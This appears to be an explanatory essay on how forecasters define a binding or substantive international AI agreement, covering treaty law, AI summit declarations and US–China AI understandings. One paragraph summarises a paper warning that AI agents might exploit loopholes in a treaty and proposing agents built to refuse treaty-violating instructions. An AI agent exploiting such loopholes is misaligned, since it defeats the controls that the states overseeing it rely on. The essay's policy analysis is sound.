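# What counts as a binding or substantive international AI agreement in forecasts

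## Why a forecast of an AI agreement depends on its definition

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which states, or organisations of states, set out how they will develop, use or regulate AI. Some of these agreements are political declarations, which express shared intentions that the signers do not mean to be legally binding. Others are treaties, which are written agreements governed by international law. By December 2026 governments had produced several declarations on AI and at least one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

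Forecasters often estimate when states will reach a "binding" or "substantive" agreement on AI. Neither word has a settled meaning in forecasting, and the same forecaster can reasonably give a very high or very low probability depending on the definition.

### How forecast questions work

People answer a forecast question by giving the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a question without an answer. Waymo, a robotaxi company, could "expand" by putting out a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these events might come months apart. Question writers therefore add resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. They also name a resolution source, the record or publication used to settle the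 question.

Loose wording in a forecast can go unnoticed for years. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured meat dish for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

Forecasting platforms differ in how much they require of a question and in who resolves it. On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' probabilities, the *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, plan for edge cases and leave little room for discretion. Volunteer moderators review each submission, but only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and they normally reject one that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.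 Metaculus' *Question Template* has a line for a primary and a secondary source.

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money and the price serves as the probability. Anyone can open a market, and its creator usually judges the outcome. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends that when something only partly happened, the creator settle the market at a percentage, such as 75% yes. On Polymarket, traders stake real money, and voters in an outside system called UMA decide disputed outcomes. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, these voters sometimes accept a consensus of credible reporting when the result looks certain, and at other times insist on the formal resolution source. So the same wording could resolve differently on different platforms.

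### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose that three people read the sentence "There will be a binding international AI agreement by 2030" on 6 December 2026.

An official who worked on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention could argue that a binding international AI agreement already exists. The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) described it as legally binding. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States and every other G7 member.

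A treaty lawyer could argue that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet binding. Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms until the state ratifies it, or formally consents to be bound. According to the Council, the Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. The Dutch Treaty Database shows only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so the Convention still needs three ratifications from member states.

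The lawyer's answer also shows why a question needs a named source. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported in an August 2025 update that the convention had passed its threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but none of them had. Anyone who settled a question from that article would have recorded a yes for an event that did not happen.

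A researcher worried about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could say that a binding agreement is far off because no state has agreed to limit their development. They have in mind something like the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. There is little sign of such a deal. On military AI, Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026) judged that neither country was likely to accept binding limits on its own capabilities.

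The official, the lawyer and the researcher can agree on every fact in this account. They differ over what the sentence means.

### Five choices that the sentence leaves open

A forecast question about an international AI agreement has to specify the agreement's legal form, the stage it must reach, the AI systems it must cover, the countries that must join, and what it must require of them.

An agreement's legal form can be a treaty or something looser. In a Manifold market on official US–China talks, near-identical statements count even as separate documents if the two governments release them within 24 hours of each other. Another Manifold market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The market requires no joint text. Its creator will count coordinated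 national policies if they are binding or enforced, so "binding" can refer to domestic rather than international law.

An official and a lawyer can disagree about whether an AI agreement counts because they have different stages of the treaty process in mind. Some forecasting questions specify the stage exactly. Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* concerns a draft treaty that would ban large training runs outside a joint laboratory. It resolves as yes if one state ratifies the treaty and deposits the document with the treaty's official record-keeper by the end of 2030, even though a treaty with only one ratification would normally bind nobody.

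"AI agreement" could mean a treaty on AI in general, on autonomous weapons only, or on frontier models only. The moratorium market excludes a ban on narrow uses such as weapons, but the sentence about 2030 does not.

An agreement between any two countries counts as "international", but most people who ask about an AI agreement probably want to know about the states where companies build frontier models. The moratorium market names the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but it can also resolve as yes if only some of them adopt the moratorium and commit to enforcing it on everyone else, so China would not have to agree.

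The last choice is how much an agreement must require of its parties. A legally binding treaty can require little, such as a yearly meeting. People who add the word "substantive" want to exclude such treaties, but they disagree about where to set the minimum.

These choices are largely independent. The lawyer would accept a treaty in force that obliges three small states to publish reports, but it would matter little to the frontier researcher. A joint declaration in which the United States and China promised to pause frontier training would matter greatly to the researcher, even though the lawyer would say that it binds no one. With only two options for each of the five choices, the sentence already has 32 possible readings.

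### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use a clairvoyance test to find such gaps before anyone makes a forecast. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), written for interviewers who get probabilities from experts, describes the test. The interviewer imagines someone who can see the future and asks whether that person could state the value of an uncertain quantity without first asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what kind of wheat, how much, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the buying or selling price was meant. The closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat on 30 June 1980 at a named Chicago exchange would pass.

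Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, called the same idea a "clarity test" in *Decision Analysis* (1988). Metaculus includes the test in its guidelines and credits it to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, although the manual is decades older than the site. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that fails the test is whether one country will be "at war" with another, since states now seldom declare war.

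Even a clairvoyant who knew every signature, ratification and training run of the next decade could not judge the sentence about 2030 without clarification. They would have to ask whether a treaty from 2024 counts or only a new one, and whether "by 2030" means before that year begins or before it ends. They would also have to ask about the five choices. By contrast, "Will the Framework Convention enter into force before 1 January 2030, according to the Council of Europe's treaty records?" needs no clarification.

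Question writers often discover gaps in their definitions only after people have started to bet. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* included the statement that there would be an international treaty or agreement centred on AI. A trader asked whether any two states would do. The creator then specified at least three countries and a legally binding text, which ruled out the Bletchley and Seoul declarations that governments had issued at AI summits in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who had traded on a looser reading now held a bet on a different event. The clarification still does not settle whether progress on an older treaty counts as an agreement "in 2026", such as the Framework Convention, which Armenia and Albania signed in 2026 and the European Union ratified.

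### Questions that are easy to settle and questions that matter

A forecasting question can be easy to settle without being useful. Anyone can check an official record in a few minutes to see whether the Framework Convention has entered into force. But the answer is of little use to a researcher worried about frontier models, because the convention could enter into force next year without slowing any training runs.

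*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording differs from its intent. A proxy is acceptable to the extent that it is informative about what people care about. Media reports are a good proxy for who won an election. Entry into force of the Framework Convention is a fair proxy for whether governments will take on legal duties about AI, but a poor one for whether they will restrain AI development.

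Looser wording also causes problems. The essay *Forecasters what do they know* observes that overly broad questions put forecasters off because they do not want to guess the whims of whoever will resolve them. Vagueness is hard to avoid even in long, careful criteria. Those of the moratorium market rest on phrases such as "serious enforcement mechanisms", and someone will have to decide what is serious. The creator reduced the problem by adding that the market should normally resolve to no if the intent to enforce is unclear. *Long list of AI questions* instead words many of its questions so that a "resolution council", a panel willing to make a judgment, could settle them, which means forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the events.

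*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper by Tetlock and collaborators, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, which may be too late for the answers to be useful. The paper proposes using a portfolio of questions instead. Metaculus similarly suggests breaking "Will the US decline as a world power?" into separate questions on economic rank, the dollar's reserve status and public debt. For AI agreements, a set might include one question on the Framework Convention's entry into force, one on any US–China treaty and one on a cap on training. No single question would measure "a binding agreement", but a reader could see which part of the idea each probability covers.

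### Why two probabilities for "an AI treaty" can differ

In 2025 Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed two questions with nearly the same title, both about whether the United States and China would join a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". One required the two countries to be party to the treaty, meaning that they had consented to be bound and that it was in force for them. The forecast was 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. The other required them only to sign, and the forecast was 26% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

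That order makes sense because the United States and China would most likely sign a new treaty of this kind before ratifying it, and a signature does not always lead to ratification. The order is not logically guaranteed, since many treaties let a state join by accession without having signed, as China did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The size of the gap is less reliable, because only 22 people had answered the first question and 26 the second, and they may not have been the same people.

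Comparing forecasts from different dates can make the disagreement look larger. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* stood at 59% for signature by 2035, with 19 forecasters. That is 34 percentage points above the 25% for being party. The signature forecast later fell to 40%, which accounts for 19 of those points, and the difference between the two questions accounts for the other 15.

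Other forecasts that a newspaper might describe as being about an "AI treaty" differ more in what they cover. Metaculus has a question on a US–China agreement to limit frontier development, and has also asked about a new international organisation for AI safety, which need not restrict anything.

| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | 16% | 2025 | Metaculus |
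| The US and China sign such a treaty | Before 2030 | 26% | 2025 | Metaculus |
| At least three G7 countries take part in a new AI safety organisation | Before 2029 | 40% | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Major powers adopt an enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development | End of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | Manifold |

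One person could consistently hold all five views. Even the 9% and the 23%, which both concern limits on frontier development, are compatible, because the moratorium market runs five years longer and can resolve as yes without China. That market is also thinly traded, so its price is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

People who see these numbers in an article or on a dashboard often see only the question's title. Metaculus tries to reduce the confusion by having moderators check, under its *Question Approval Checklist*, that a headline neither overstates nor understates the resolution criteria. But a short headline cannot include all five choices. Two different forecasts of "an AI treaty" show a disagreement between forecasters only if the criteria, deadlines and forecast dates match.

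## How a treaty differs from a political declaration

People who forecast a "binding" AI agreement usually mean one that binds states in international law, and states normally bind themselves by treaty. The definition of a treaty in Article 2(1)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers some documents that few people would call treaties, such as the minutes of a meeting, but it excludes most of what governments have agreed about AI.

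### The definition in the Vienna Convention

A treaty must be "an international agreement", so at least two sides must have consented to it. A promise by one government is not a treaty, although it can create legal duties. In 1974 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. If the United States or China alone announced a pause in frontier training, the announcement might be legally binding, but it would not be an international agreement.

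The agreement must be "concluded between States". A companion convention of 1986 extends the definition to agreements that include international organisations, such as the European Union, but it does not cover agreements with companies. In 1952 the ICJ held that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, and rejected the United Kingdom's argument that it was also a treaty between the two governments.

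The agreement must be "in written form". States can also bind themselves orally, but the Convention's rules do not cover such agreements.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty must be "governed by international law". Domestic law usually governs a lease of an embassy building from one government to another, and governments that issue a political declaration do not intend any law to govern it. This requirement is the main difference between treaties and declarations, but the Convention gives no test for applying it. In a report published by the United Nations (2025), the French lawyer Mathias Forteau found that courts and most scholars look for the intention of the parties.

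A treaty can consist of "two or more related instruments", such as an exchange of letters, and it is a treaty "whatever its particular designation". Governments have called treaties charters, protocols, pacts and exchanges of notes. Titles can be misleading. In 2017 the ICJ found that a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. In 2025 it found that a "Convention" that Gabon relied on in a border dispute with Equatorial Guinea was not a treaty.

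The definition sets no minimum for how much a treaty must require.

### How courts infer an intention to be bound

States seldom ask a court to decide whether a document is a treaty unless another question in the case depends on the answer. In the best-known cases, one state cited a document to argue that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could, or could not, hear a dispute.

Greece and Turkey disagreed over the continental shelf under the Aegean Sea. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint press communiqué stating that the ICJ should resolve the dispute. Greece then went to the ICJ alone, relying on the communiqué. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the judges accepted that a press communiqué could be a binding agreement. They looked above all at its wording and the circumstances in which the two governments had written it, and concluded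 that the prime ministers had not made an unconditional commitment to go to court, so the ICJ could not hear the case.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the ICJ held that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The meeting took place in Doha in December 1990, and the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes. These provided that the Saudi king would continue to mediate until May 1991, after which Qatar and Bahrain could take their territorial dispute to the ICJ. Bahrain's foreign minister later stated that he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement. The Court held that the minutes were more than a record of a discussion because they listed commitments, and that the minister's later account of his intentions could not override the text he had signed.

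In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the Court considered a 2009 memorandum of understanding on the two states' claims to the seabed off their coasts and found several signs that it was binding. The ministers who signed it declared that their governments had authorised them to do so, and one clause provided that it would enter into force on signature. Kenya had registered it with the UN, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. Kenya still lost its argument, because the Court found that the memorandum, though binding, did not require the two states to settle their sea boundary outside court.

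After the Qatar case, some scholars worried that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) no longer treated states' intention to be legally bound as important. According to Forteau's report for the United Nations, a 2018 judgment in a case between Bolivia and Chile removed that doubt, because the ICJ looked at all the evidence for such an intention. Forteau says this intention is what has to be proved, using the wording, clauses and circumstances as evidence.

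An arbitration between the Philippines and China may be the closest precedent for AI declarations. The tribunal ruled that a 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, signed by China and the Southeast Asian states, was not binding. The declaration had some features of a treaty, including a preamble, the term "Parties" for its signers, and two uses of "undertake", a word common in treaties. But elsewhere the signers mostly reaffirmed existing duties or promised to keep talking, and records from the negotiations suggested that they had wanted a political document. The tribunal also rejected China's argument that a series of political statements had become binding by reinforcing one another. By the same reasoning, a series of AI summit declarations would not become a treaty.

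### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been trying since 2023 to clarify how non-binding agreements differ from treaties. Forteau leads the work. The Commission couldn't debate Forteau's second report in 2025 because its session was shortened (International Law Commission, 2025), but it took the report up in 2026 and provisionally adopted five "draft conclusions". The Norwegian lawyer Fife presented them to the Commission on 5 June (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). The Commission issued its report on the year's work on 14 September.

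Under the draft conclusions, an agreement's legal status depends on what the participants intended, which interpreters must assess case by case. Forteau had proposed that an express statement of legal status be "sufficient" to identify that intention, but the adopted wording makes a statement that an agreement is not binding "normally sufficient" (Santalova, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The members allowed for a text that disclaims legal force in one clause but contradicts the disclaimer in another, for instance by sending disputes to a court. They also agreed that the lack of a disclaimer does not make an agreement binding.

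The Commission has not yet adopted a list of signs for judging whether a document is binding when it does not state its legal status, and expects to discuss one in 2027. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* (2026), the Argentine member complained about the slow pace and wanted a list in 2026. He also thought that an express disclaimer should settle the matter without a search for other evidence. Until the Commission agrees on a list, someone resolving a forecast question has to work from the court cases and Forteau's survey of them. The Commission's finished conclusions would offer clarification but would not bind states.

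### Signs of a treaty

Forteau's survey covers nine kinds of evidence: the wording, the form and title, the types of clause, the rank and powers of the people who made the agreement, the circumstances of the negotiation, how states adopted it, registration, each state's domestic procedures, and what the states did afterwards. A forecaster can check some of these by reading the document.

Treaty drafters usually write "shall", and sometimes "undertake" or "agree". Drafters of non-binding texts tend to prefer "will", "should", "intend" or "aim". No single word determines whether a text is binding, as the South China Sea case showed.

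A treaty normally ends with final clauses, which set out how states can join or leave it, when it enters into force, and who keeps the official copy. Political declarations rarely need them.

If a text requires states to ratify it, its drafters almost certainly meant it to be a treaty. A text without that requirement can still be a treaty, because some treaties, like the memorandum between Somalia and Kenya, become binding when they are signed.

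Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN. Registration is good evidence that a state regarded a text as binding, but UN staff register texts without ruling on whether they are binding. In the Qatar case, the ICJ held that late registration did not make the minutes any less binding. States can also signal that a text is not binding by stating in it that it is not eligible for registration, as they did in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and human rights in Europe.

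### Four AI texts

| Sign | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | New Delhi declaration (2026) | AI Opportunity Partnership | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical verbs | affirm, resolve, encourage | recognise, take note | aim, plan, intend | commit, agree, recognise |
| Obligations with "shall" | None | None | None | None |
| Ratification or entry into force | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
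| Registration or depositary | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Participants | 28 states and the EU | About 90 states and international organisations | "The undersigned" | States and companies |

The Bletchley Declaration is a political declaration by every sign in the table. It was issued at the first AI safety summit, hosted by the United Kingdom in November 2023, and both the United States and China joined it. In its firmest passages, the governments "resolve" to work together and to support research on the safety of frontier models. It ends with a list of the countries represented at the summit, without signatures.

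The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 followed a summit on the impact of AI and had about three times as many participants. They endorsed the declaration but did not sign a treaty, and its main initiatives are voluntary. A declaration does not become more binding when more participants endorse it, although it does become more international.

The AI Opportunity Partnership is a short joint statement about investment, supply chains and rules that favour innovation. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses mostly non-binding verbs: the signers "support", "aim", "plan", "seek", "endeavor", "intend" and "aspire". They also say they "will" explore joint exports, but this commits them only to looking into the idea. The ministry's copy opens with "We, the undersigned" but lists no signers and has no date, so a forecast question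 about who joined, or by when, would need another resolution source.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France hosted on 9 November 2026, is harder to classify. Its signers "commit" to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. They "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels, and developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training. Heads of state and government signed it, and they can bind their countries without special authorisation. A forecaster who looked only at the verbs and signatures could reasonably suspect that it is a treaty.

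Most of the other evidence suggests that the Call is a declaration. It has no final clauses, and many of its promises are loose. For example, the common evaluation framework "would" rest on shared standards, and the signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Companies signed the same text as governments, and its main commitments apply jointly to "policy makers, researchers and developers", so it is hard to read as an agreement between states under international law. The Call contains no disclaimer, but under the Commission's draft conclusions, the lack of one does not make it binding.

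The published copies also differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signers, with the list still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaves out the company Sakana AI, and has no civil society signers. According to both copies, everyone listed signed on 9 November. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty would normally have a depositary with one official text and one list of signatures. Without a depositary, the question "How many states signed the Paris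 Call on 9 November?" could resolve as six or nine.

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Making the Call a treaty would not by itself answer that objection, since many treaties also lack them.

### UN resolutions and the call for a "global framework"

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions as an organ of the UN, by vote or by consensus, and no state signs or ratifies them. A resolution is therefore neither a treaty nor a declaration between states, and Forteau's report for the United Nations treats it as the act of a single organisation, however many states voted for it. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. In March 2024, for example, it adopted by consensus a US-led resolution encouraging "safe, secure and trustworthy"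 AI.

The Assembly can also use a resolution to adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, as it did with a convention on cybercrime in December 2024. That decision did not bind any state to the convention's terms, though news outlets reported that the UN had adopted a treaty. A question about whether "the UN adopts an AI treaty" could therefore resolve as yes well before the treaty binds any state.

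On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. A framework can be a treaty, like the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, or a voluntary agreement, like the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments could answer the call with a treaty, a General Assembly resolution, a declaration or a new institution. The call also leaves open which countries would have to join and whether the overseers could do more than publish reports. The deadline could mean finishing a text by November 2027 or having the framework working by then.

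### Three kinds of US agreement

In US law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in the Vienna Convention. Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. The president, not the Senate, then ratifies it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

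Most of the agreements that bind the United States are executive agreements rather than treaties approved by the Senate. The president can make an executive agreement with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, under an earlier statute or treaty, or under the president's own constitutional powers. Under international law, these agreements have the same status as treaties that the Senate has approved. In 2016, for example, Barack Obama made the United States a party to the Paris climate agreement without sending it to the Senate.

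The US government also makes non-binding agreements. Since 2023, federal law has required the executive branch to report the more important ones to Congress, along with binding executive agreements. Reporting an agreement does not change its legal status, so its inclusion in a report does not prove that it is binding.

Suppose a forecasting question asks "Will the United States ratify an AI treaty by 2030?", and the president joins a binding agreement with China as an executive agreement. A US constitutional lawyer could answer no because the Senate never voted, while an international lawyer could answer yes because the United States has consented to a treaty in the Vienna Convention's sense. A question writer who cares about international law can avoid the dispute by asking whether the United States "consents to be bound under international law, by any domestic procedure". One who wants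 to measure support in Congress can ask about the Senate's vote.

Oyarzábal warned the Commission that governments could use non-binding agreements to get around legislatures that must approve treaties. If a president expects to lose a Senate vote on AI, a declaration or an executive agreement becomes more attractive. A low probability of Senate approval is therefore weak evidence that the US will make no agreement at all.

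### Binding, enforceable and effective

An agreement is binding if breaking it violates international law. It is enforceable if someone can make states comply or penalize them when they don't. It is effective if states behave differently because of it. An agreement can have any one of these properties without the others.

Most treaties are hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, which is why Greece, Qatar and Kenya disputed whether it could hear their cases. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 bound its parties to renounce war as an instrument of national policy, but it provided no way to enforce that commitment. Japan was a party when it invaded Manchuria in 1931.

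*Treaty-Following AI* points out that a treaty on advanced AI might require states to accept intrusive monitoring of how they use AI agents, which could reveal secrets. A state that had agreed to share the benefits of AI might also stop doing so later, and AI agents might exploit loopholes in the treaty. The paper proposes that states build agents that follow instructions except when doing so would violate a designated treaty. If that worked, the agents' design would enforce the agreement without a court. In principle, governments could also configure their agents to obey a political declaration, so this form of enforcement does not depend on legal force.

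Non-binding agreements can also have indirect legal effects. Fife notes that they may help courts interpret an existing treaty, and that they can have binding effects under a country's own law. Oyarzábal made a similar point to the Commission. For example, a government that promised shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call could later pass a law requiring them. Developers in that country would then have a binding duty, but the Call itself would still not bind any state.

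### Whether forecasts should count non-binding agreements

Someone who cares mainly about what governments do has good reason to count non-binding agreements. Governments may promise more when breaking a promise has no legal consequences, and they can often act sooner without waiting for legislative approval. Non-binding agreements can also include companies, which treaties cannot do directly.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a strong example of a non-binding agreement that changed what a state did. The US State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Yet by January 2016 Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, and international inspectors had checked the work. Relief from sanctions gave Iran a reason to comply, so the deal's success is weak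 evidence about declarations that offer their signers nothing in return. The United States left in 2018. A treaty would have made leaving harder to justify legally, but many treaties also allow states to withdraw.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the United States and China make a treaty to pause frontier training, and a separate 15% chance that they only declare the same pause. Suppose also that they would keep the pause 80% of the time under the treaty and 40% under the declaration. The treaty then adds 4 percentage points to the probability of a real pause (0.05 × 0.8), and the declaration adds 6 (0.15 × 0.4). Under these assumptions, a forecast that covered only treaties would miss the more likely route to a pause, even though the two countries would be half as likely to keep a pause they had only declared.

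Whether states reach an agreement is a separate question from whether they comply with it. If only effective agreements counted, nobody could resolve a forecast question when governments announced a deal. Someone would have to wait, perhaps for years, and then judge what the signers would have done without it. Compliance alone would not show that the deal had an effect, because states and companies often promise what they already do. In the Paris Call, for example, developers promise to support independent evaluations "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allowed such evaluations could keep this promise without changing anything.

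The reply is right about how to word a question, but it doesn't justify ignoring declarations. In the invented example, a forecaster could ask separately whether the two countries will make a binding treaty, whether they will declare a pause in any form, and whether frontier training will actually stop. The 15% would then count towards the probability of a declared pause without inflating the probability of a binding one.

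## The US–China understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the leaders of the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, have announced several understandings on AI. No joint text of any of them is known. Each government usually issues its own summary of a meeting, called a readout or fact sheet, so anyone resolving a forecast question has to decide whether the two summaries describe the same agreement.

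### Lima, November 2024

US and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks ended with very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Nobody signed a document, but both governments wrote in their separate summaries that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

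The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the use of AI to detect an attack or choose targets, and it puts no limit on how either country develops AI. "Affirming the need" for something is also weaker than promising it. Nor was the understanding a treaty, which would have continued to bind the United States under its next president, so Donald Trump had no legal duty to keep what Biden had agreed.

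### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, renewed access for American beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, translated Guo as saying that the leaders had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue". A single conversation would satisfy Xinhua's wording, but "launch" suggests a lasting forum.

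The White House fact sheet's omission of the dialogue did not mean that the US government disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already spoken about the dialogue, and The Standard reported that Guo was confirming his remarks. The White House did not put the dialogue in writing until September, so a forecast question with a deadline of 30 June would have closed with only a Chinese press briefing and Bessent's spoken remarks as evidence.

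Some news outlets called the May announcement a signed safety pact, while others reported that the two sides had signed nothing. Neither Guo's statement nor the fact sheet mentions signing anything about AI. Guo announced a plan to talk, with no date, agenda or safety rule. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialists also saw the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

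### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments wrote down what they had agreed about AI. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list of eight outcomes appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares that list with the passages of the fact sheet reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

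| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
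| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The White House and Chinese sentences are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together, but the differences could still decide a forecast question. For a question on whether the two countries would establish an AI dialogue by 30 September, the White House text would support a yes, while the Chinese text could mean that they had only agreed to establish one later.

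The name is also misleading. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Someone who searched for a US–China agreement on superintelligence would find the September fact sheet, but it describes talks about AI in general.

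Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) called the arrangement a "pact" but said it was unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Agreeing to establish the channel is a different event from opening it, and there has been no clear announcement that it has opened.

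US officials also played down how far the talks might go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

The Chinese list ends with a separate military item, a plan for the two countries' armed forces to finish a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and staying in contact during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, covered this memorandum alongside the AI channel, and the two are easy to confuse. The memorandum is meant to be a signed document between militaries about crises of any kind, while the AI channel is an arrangement between governments about AI incidents, with no announced plan for a signed text. If the militaries sign the memorandum in 2027, that alone should not settle a question about an AI agreement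 unless the memorandum includes terms on AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent previewed the next summit in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

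Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose an officer approves an attack by a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the last version, because a person was involved in launching it, but would arguably break the first.

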